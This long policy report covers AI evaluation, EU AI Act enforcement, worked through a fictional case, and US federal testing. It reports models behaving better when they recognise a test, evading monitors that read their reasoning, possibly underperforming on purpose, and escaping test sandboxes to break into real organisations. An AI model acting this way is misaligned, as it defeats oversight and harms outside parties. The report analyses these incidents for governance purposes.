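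Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 2 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, the testers will see about 20 shortcuts. If a later version has the same habit but recognises nine tests in ten, they will see about two. The developer could report a 90 per cent improvement, although users would encounter as many shortcuts as before.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI replayed a test in which a Claude model had misbehaved. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. Some of the improvement may be real and some may come from recognizing the test, but the replay alone cannot show how much.

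Signs of awareness are also hard to count. Testers look for them partly in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The GPT-6.2 Astra card also reported that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI cites evaluation awareness as one reason that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

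A model's awareness that it is being tested does the most harm to tests of what it would be willing to do. The Zero Energy result is still evidence of ability even if the models knew that the network was a simulation, because they had to find a way in. It doesn't show whether they would attack a real company if a user asked them to. Awareness can also make a failure in a test of ability unreliable, since a model might do badly on purpose.

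Testers can respond by making tests more realistic, but this can make the tests themselves dangerous. In one cyber evaluation on the open internet, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Known dangers and outside access

Tests still catch dangers that people already know how to look for, which might otherwise become clear only after someone is harmed. OpenAI's preliminary evaluations of Astra could not rule out the Critical level, so the company scaled up its testing of the safeguards before release. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. AISI's results fit both judgements, since Astra broke into Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

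A test that finds a dangerous ability can justify a restriction, such as letting only vetted security firms use the model's hacking skills, even when nobody can estimate the risk precisely. Withdrawal needs more evidence, because it also takes the model away from people who use it safely. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says that setting and evaluating thresholds for cyber risk is challenging and that many abilities that help attackers also help defenders. For example, a company can use a model that is able to break into its network to find weaknesses before attackers do.

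How far readers can rely on a test also depends on what outsiders may see and publish. Early in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states whether any of the companies had removed information that mattered to its conclusions. Disclosing this is a useful minimum standard because it lets readers tell whether they are seeing the full basis for a finding.

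METR's two autumn assessments of Anthropic show how access and openness can conflict. For its October review of misalignment, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. For its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR received extensive non-public data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

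Evaluators that need a developer's consent, such as METR and the US government's testers at CAISI, have to negotiate such terms. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence could read what METR had to leave out. It might still struggle to reach a decision, because much of the redacted evidence could be read in several plausible ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

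## The European Union: how a model could be restricted, withdrawn or recalled

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to demand a provider's documents, test its model, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider that refuses.

The powers are in Articles 90 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. An implementing regulation is a law that the European Commission adopts to fill in the details of an Act, here with the approval of a committee of member states. This one took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

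A fictional example can show how the powers fit together. A company called Aubrac AI launches a model, Heron, on 1 October 2027. Heron helps with hacking only if the customer is a security firm whose identity Aubrac has checked. On 10 January 2028, researchers discover that anyone can pass the check with forged company papers. They report this to the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office.

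### The alert and the request for documents

*Article 90*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the rule that a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert. The panel has 60 members, according to the European Commission, so an alert needs at least 31 votes. On 24 January, 35 members vote to send an alert about Heron.

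The Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can act without one. A company that builds products on a model can also complain about the model's provider, but it often depends on that provider for its own business. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, warned that a provider might retaliate with worse access or higher prices. Uuk wanted the rules to keep complainants' names confidential. The final regulation protects confidential information in general but does not mention complainants' identities.

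The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and contacts Aubrac. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the Commission request the documents the Act requires providers to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to show that the provider has broken a rule. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Aubrac's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Aubrac remains responsible for what they send.

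On 31 January the Commission asks for all of Aubrac's tests of the identity check and gives it three weeks to reply. Aubrac could ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. Instead it replies on 21 February that it has repaired the check.

### Testing the model

If the AI Office doubts that a repair works, *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows it to evaluate the model itself after consulting the Board. It can do this to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only after finding the provider's documents insufficient. It can also test a model with systemic risk, without that first step, to investigate systemic risks at EU level.

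The Commission first issues a decision specifying what access it wants and by when. The Act mentions APIs and source code. The implementing regulation adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using the model. The access can be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees. The provider must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the tests, such as a low hourly limit on questions.

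CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to the March 2026 draft of these rules. It argued that the Commission should normally use an API and treat deeper access as a last resort, because source code and weights are a company's most valuable secrets. Uuk supported deep access. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The final text requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which providers could cite to contest the access requested, but it keeps access at employee level.

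According to PPC Land (2026), AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that a provider could not contest the terms before it had to comply. The final regulation lets a provider ask for a longer deadline but creates no procedure for challenging the access itself.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do. Uuk considers this proportionate, since a provider that could watch the tests could adapt its model to them. CCIA Europe replied that companies use logs to detect intruders and that Article 55 itself requires strong cybersecurity. This concern is serious, because security teams try to prevent outsiders from having unlogged access to a model's weights. CCIA Europe proposed a controlled environment that keeps records while protecting the tests' confidentiality. The final wording allows for this, because the Commission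 may require logging to be disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation.

Outside experts may test models for the Commission. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider any ties to providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months, but a tie does not automatically disqualify anyone. Uuk pointed out that the European Medicines Agency bars its experts from having worked for the drug industry in the previous three years. He still proposed tolerating past ties until August 2028, because so few people are qualified to test these models.

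A provider can raise reasoned concerns about an expert's qualifications or independence, which the draft did not allow, but it has no veto. The Commission may dismiss an expert if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that the person does not meet the criteria.

On 6 March the Commission demands access to Heron and to its identity check. Aubrac objects to one of the two experts because she advised a competitor 18 months earlier, but the Commission keeps her. By 28 April the experts have repeatedly passed the repaired check with the papers of real firms that have closed.

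### Commitments and measures

Article 93 now becomes relevant. "Where necessary and appropriate", the European Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, on documentation and authorised representatives
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

Only a request to reduce a risk depends on an evaluation. As the text stands, the Commission could request a withdrawal without first testing the model or trying a milder measure. However, the general EU principle of proportionality would probably require it to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

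The list also covers Articles 53 and 54 but omits Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and limit systemic risks. The Commission can fine a provider for neglecting those duties. But if it wants the provider to redo a poor risk assessment, it has to treat the new assessment as a way of reducing a risk, so it must first carry out its own evaluation.

Before requesting any measure, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the provider. A provider of a model with systemic risk may then offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to competition law, under which a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules.

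In May, Aubrac offers to have its staff verify every security firm by telephone, starting in November. Accepting the offer would end the case and leave Heron on the market, but the Commission decides that six months is too long to wait. On 12 June, it tells Aubrac that it intends to request Heron's withdrawal.

Aubrac now has the right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights that makers of ordinary goods have under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, inform the company of its legal remedies, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond, which for Aubrac means until 26 June.

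The company argues that it should instead be allowed to block all hacking requests in the EU and leave the rest of Heron available. This is its best argument, because such a restriction would spare the customers who use Heron for other work. The Commission answers that its experts also defeated the filter that would block the requests. On 3 July, the Commission requests the withdrawal, almost six months after the researchers' discovery. The law fixes only one of these intervals, the ten working days, so a real case could take more or less time.

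### A request backed by a fine

A request under Article 93 is most naturally read as an order, although the word "request" suggests that Aubrac could decline. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows a fine for failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93. *Recital 164*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also describes such requests as a means of making the duties "enforceable".

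However, the Commission cannot carry out the order itself. Article 93 applies only to providers and does not let the Commission switch off a model or order an app store or cloud company to do so. If Aubrac paid the fine and kept Heron running, the Commission would have to look for other legal means.

The wording could also matter in court. The EU courts generally annul only acts that have binding legal effects, and the Act does not settle whether the request has them. Aubrac would argue that the threat of a fine makes the request binding, so that it can challenge the withdrawal immediately. If the judges disagreed, Aubrac would have to disobey, wait for the fine and challenge that.

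### The urgent route

Suppose instead that criminals were already using forged papers when the researchers came forward, and that two hospitals had lost access to their patient records. Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market, but only before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must show that the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence on first examination points to a breach of the Act.

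The AI Office already has Aubrac's Model Report on Heron, which shows that the company never tested the identity check with forged papers. This omission looks like a breach of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. On 12 January, two days after the discovery, the Commission orders Aubrac to stop offering Heron in the EU. Article 5(3) does not require an alert, a consultation of the Board or an evaluation.

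It also does not mention a hearing, but Aubrac still has its rights under the 2019 regulation, which lets an authority act first in an urgent case but requires it to hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and review the measure promptly. Aubrac can try to show that it has fixed the check, that the evidence is wrong, or that blocking hacking requests would be enough. Article 5(3) sets no end date for the order and does not specify what happens to it once proceedings open. To make the stop permanent, the Commission would be wise to follow the order with a request for withdrawal under Article 93.

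The need to show an infringement limits this route more than the need to show danger. If Aubrac had tested the check thoroughly and criminals had got past it with a method nobody foresaw, there might be no infringement. The Commission would then have to use Article 93, which does not require one, and rely on the exception that lets it postpone the hearing in an urgent case. Article 93 may be safer even against a careless provider, because the legal basis of Article 5(3) is open to challenge.

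CCIA Europe opposed the interim-measures provision during the consultation. It argued that an implementing regulation cannot create powers that the Act lacks, and that EU law provides for interim measures of this kind only against AI systems. It also warned that such measures could disrupt many products built on a model and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. It asked the Commission to delete the provision, or at least to add a right to be heard and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The Commission kept the provision without adding either safeguard.

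Part of this objection goes too far, since Article 93 expressly covers the withdrawal of models. The point about implementing powers is harder to answer. The Act authorises the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that takes a product off the market does not fit easily under either heading, and the regulation's recitals do not explain it. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, so the Commission might have to fine Aubrac for the original breach instead. A court could annul Article 5(3) without affecting Article 93.

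Uuk, by contrast, wanted a stronger interim power. He called it "arbitrary" to limit the power to the period before proceedings, because investigations of complex models take time and a danger may emerge halfway through. The Commission kept that limit too. He also asked for confirmation that the power covers models already on the market. The Commission did not give it, but the wording of Article 5(3) favours that reading. The article uses the term "making available", which in the Act covers any supply for distribution or use, not only the first, so a company that continues to serve a model to users is still supplying it.

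### The fine

If Aubrac ignores the request of 3 July, the Commission can open proceedings and fine the company if it finds that it acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Aubrac's turnover was €100 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
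|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million (Aubrac) | €3 million | €15 million | 15 per cent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 per cent |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3 per cent |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. The same maximum applies to infringing the Act, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a requested measure. Article 101 contains no lower tier for failures over information and access, although Christoph gives one of 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider has made.

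A large provider might still find it cheaper to pay the fine than to comply. If the company with €40 billion in turnover earned €6 billion a year from a model in the EU, that revenue would cover a €1.2 billion fine in about 73 days. A penalty that grew with each day of non-compliance would remove that incentive. Both Article 101 and the implementing regulation refer to "periodic penalty payments", but Uuk noted that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission could impose them or how large they could be. The final regulation does not specify this either.

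Before the Commission can fine Aubrac, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The draft had proposed 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The reply can be at most 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, or roughly 40,000 words, but supporting evidence can go in annexes that do not count toward the limit.

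Aubrac can also ask to see the file once it has the findings. The company receives the documents that the findings cite, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Aubrac names in advance can normally read the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' internal papers, but they may not share it with Aubrac. If one of them goes to work for Aubrac or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years, the Commission must be told. These limits protect rivals' secrets, but Heron's engineers, who are best placed to spot a mistake in a technical finding, may never see some of the evidence as a result.

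The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement is continuing, from the day it stops. A request for information or another investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If Aubrac withdrew Heron on 1 September 2028, the Commission would have until September 2033, or until September 2038 at the latest if it kept investigating. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to enforce payment.

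The Commission can reopen the case after closing it without a fine, for instance if Aubrac breaks a binding commitment or turns out to have supplied misleading information. CCIA Europe objected that the draft allowed reopening "at any time" and left companies in permanent uncertainty. The final text drops those words, but the reasons it lists for reopening are still only examples.

Aubrac can appeal against a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Court has this full power of review only over fines. A challenge to the withdrawal itself would follow the ordinary rules of EU law, under which judges can annul a decision but cannot replace it with a milder measure. Going to court does not suspend the decision unless the judges grant a separate request to do so.

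### Products built on the model

Suppose a Dutch company sells hospitals a scheduling program that sends queries to Heron through an API, and a German company has a licensed copy of Heron on its own servers. The Commission's request goes to Aubrac, but it could stop both companies' products from working.

The effect on the Dutch and German companies is uncertain, because the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. If those definitions applied to Heron by analogy, a withdrawal might only stop Aubrac from taking new customers, and the Commission would need a recall to reach the two companies. But if every answer sent through an API counts as a new supply, a withdrawal would disable the Dutch program at once and leave the German copy running. The Commission could avoid this uncertainty by specifying the supply routes, customers and dates in its request.

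Only the provider has a right to the ten-day hearing, and neither Article 93 nor the implementing regulation requires notice or a transition period for the two companies. Their products are separate AI systems, and nothing in Article 93 makes a product unlawful because the model inside it is no longer on the market. The companies' strongest protection in the text is the condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". Cutting off hospital software overnight could harm patients, so the Commission would have good reason to stop new sales and hacking requests immediately but give existing customers time to switch to another model.

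### Staff and the preference for dialogue

The AI Office needs people who can run such a case. The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave a broader count, reported by Agence Europe, of 40 people working on AI safety among the AI Office's 140 staff. The evaluation unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

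Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the AI Office had too few resources for its tasks. The Next Web reported that the office and its outside evaluators had also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The new powers solve that problem, because providers can no longer refuse access without risking a fine, but the office also needs people with the time and skill to test the models.

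The AI Office may favour dialogue partly because its staff is small. In guidance on its new powers, the European Commission wrote that its talks with providers would continue after 2 August and, "if anything, intensify". Talks are quicker than proceedings, and engineers may be franker in them than lawyers are in a formal reply. The value of the talks depends on what the AI Office does when a provider stalls. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office wants to avoid confrontation.

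Christoph points to the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months after the law's first duties took effect for large platforms in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but in his account they persuaded platforms to take the rules seriously. Under the AI Act, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

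## The European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The first test of these powers concerns incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed before the Commission had them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that its models had hacked into three outside organisations. The Commission has since questioned both companies. By 6 December it had not announced formal proceedings against either, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing.

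### How many incidents there were

Press reports often mention one incident for each company. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes break-ins at four organisations: Hugging Face in OpenAI's case, and three others in Anthropic's. Both companies' totals later rose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, but not a separate one that UK government testers had reported. In those four cases, the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

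Cornelißen (2026) gives dates for two more cases involving OpenAI's agents in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google then disclosed a similar incident.

| Developer | Who was affected | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems, which distributes software packages (May) | Researchers published it on 11 September |
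| OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July |
| OpenAI | DseWiki, a website in Graz, Austria | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July |
| Anthropic | A fourth case | Anthropic disclosed it by 9 September |
| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September |

The Graz case may not have been a break-in, since OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board. It matters to the Commission because the site is in the EU. The table may be incomplete, and the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how many incidents there had been.

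### The first formal requests

Until August the Commission depended on the companies' cooperation. It had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers took effect, officials said they were in talks with both companies about the break-ins, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

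The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Reports differ on how many companies received these requests. Cornelißen writes that they went to more than 30 providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Commissioner Virkkunen, reports that questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Separate questions about safety and security went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not name them or say how many there were.

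The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received the Commission's August requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Cornelißen adds that the requests went mainly to companies outside such talks, and that the Commission would not say whether these two had received one. Both were in talks, so the Commission may have left them out. But on 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This suggests that OpenAI and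 Anthropic were included, since both are leading developers.

### Incident reports and talk of a recall

On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the Graz website, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Whether OpenAI was late depends on when it filed and on whether agents leaving messages on a website count as a serious incident.

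The RubyGems case is clearer. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a report the Act required. That statement presupposes that the reporting duty covers models that escape from a test, which is the point in dispute. OpenAI's report on Graz does not settle that point either, since a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

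By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Agence Europe, Anthropic had offered ENISA access to its Mythos model before the Commission could compel it to. ENISA's access is therefore weak evidence of what the new powers can achieve, although a company may cooperate more readily when it knows the Commission could soon demand access.

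On 11 September, the day researchers published the RubyGems case, a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents. Regnier said it was high time for the providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier did not propose recalling any particular model, and the Commission declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

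### The questions of October and November

On 14 October Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, says that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models' use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so her speech alone does not show that the two companies had received new questions. However, Bloomberg's sources date the requests about the break-ins to October.

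According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If they are, a developer may be slower to notice the next escape, and its incident reports will be less complete.

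On 4 December Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson, however, said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Stanciuc's account of 6 December reports no further step.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

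The Act's duties for models apply to providers that place a model on the EU market. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a guide to the Act, also says that the Act does not apply to these activities.

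Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, relied on this exemption when he told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He said its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service because it escaped. The wording supports him, because the Act's definition of "putting into service" requires a supply for an intended purpose, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. That definition mentions only AI systems, although Article 2 also uses the term for models.

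The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. An anonymous official took a narrower position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

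The comparison with biosafety supports regulating these tests, but it does not show that the AI Act already covers them. Biosafety rules apply to the laboratory itself, whether or not it sells anything. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around placing products on the market and putting them into service. The Act has no general rule that covers an unreleased model just because it affects the EU market.

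The Commission could also rely on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that attacks a real company has acted outside the simulation, but the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well. Even if the exemption did not apply, the Commission would have to show that the provider had duties for the model in question.

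The rest of the Act better supports the view that duties apply before release. The early notification duty, the mention of "development" in Article 55 and the call for prior evaluation in Recital 114 would make little sense if a provider could ignore systemic risk until release. The Code, which both companies have signed, also requires tests before release. But it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so a company that broke the Code during an exempt test would not necessarily have broken the law.

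The two sides' readings are partly compatible. A provider may be free to experiment without supervision, yet have to show, once it releases a model, that it dealt with the risks that arose during development. The Commission would then ask whether the company took the escape into account when it judged the released model safe, rather than punish the escape itself. Bloomberg's sources suggested more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The narrower argument would be easier to defend in court because it depends on a release, but it would not cover a model that the company never releases.

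Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so it would not protect a company whose model was already on sale in the EU when it escaped. Euronews reported that the break-ins happened before the models reached the EU market. If that is correct for every model involved, the Commission cannot use its easiest argument, that the models were already on sale.

### Models used only inside the company

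According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover such models even if they are never released to the public. This question matters beyond break-ins because AI companies use their own models heavily in research and development, including to build the next models.

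Recital 97 gives some support to both sides. It says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply to other internal uses. A company that relies on an unreleased model to write the code of a chatbot it sells in Europe might find it hard to argue that this use is not essential. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations", because of the harm they could do.

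The next sentence excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers an internal research model. It could also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service only for scientific research. The Commission would answer that a model stops being only a research tool once staff use it for ordinary work.

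The company's strongest reply is that it has not placed the model on the EU market. Article 2 applies the model rules to providers that place models on the market in the Union, and a model that American staff use on American servers has not obviously reached any market. A recital can help a court interpret that condition but cannot remove it. The Commission therefore has a stronger case where an unreleased model helps deliver a service in the EU than where staff use it only for experiments. The word "relevant" in the recital also leaves open which obligations would apply.

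A practical argument for the wider reading is that, if internal use never counts, a developer can run its most dangerous model for months with fewer legal duties than it would have for a weaker model on sale. But a rule that covered every experiment would require companies to assess risks before they had learned what a model could do, and would leave little of the Act's research exemption.

### From a power to a decision

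The requests for information show that the Commission can start an inquiry before anyone settles these arguments. Both companies are providers of models already on the EU market, and both replied. The Commission has to establish what happened, which model was responsible, whether that model was covered, and which duty the company breached before it can go further.

The Article 55 duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents and Anthropic's first three. The companies could also argue, therefore, that the Commission may not fine them for conduct before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case against a breach that continued afterward, such as a company's continued failure to report an incident or correct a risk assessment.

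A restriction or withdrawal may not address the problem either. OpenAI cannot withdraw a model it never offered on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or have shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested measures aimed at the next test, such as limiting a model's internet access until the company has solved its safety problems. Such a limit would probably count as reducing a systemic risk under Article 93, so the Commission would first have to evaluate the model.

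The Commission also faces conflicting pressures. In November, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what providers say about their own tests. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers exist but wants the AI Office to have more political backing, money and technical expertise. On the other side, The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google in July under a different law. These pressures don't show why the Commission has moved at its present pace, and careful questions are a reasonable way to begin a case in which the facts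 and law are disputed.

Four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had publicly discussed recalls but had announced no finding against either company. Formal proceedings would bring it closer to imposing a fine, but it would still have to send each company its preliminary findings and wait for the reply.

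## The United States: federal testing by agreement

No US federal law requires a developer to submit a general-purpose model for testing, so CAISI depends on agreements with the companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second testing scheme, also formally voluntary, led by intelligence, cybersecurity and financial officials. Within weeks, OpenAI was offering a new model only to customers the government had approved.

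### The agreements with five developers

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Both were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. The government therefore could not have enforced them in court if a company had withheld a model.

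The institute later became CAISI, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total may include tests of models already on the market, because the agreements cover those too.

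CAISI tests for abilities that matter to national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards. As with the UK's Zero Energy tests, this shows what a model can do but not what the public version's safeguards would allow. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run in classified facilities, where testers can use questions that would reveal secrets. CAISI also uses the agreements to track how American models compare with foreign ones.

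CAISI has no power to delay a release. NIST describes the intended result of its work as "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to do about a bad finding.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties on private companies unless an existing law gives the president that power. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a benchmark and a framework.

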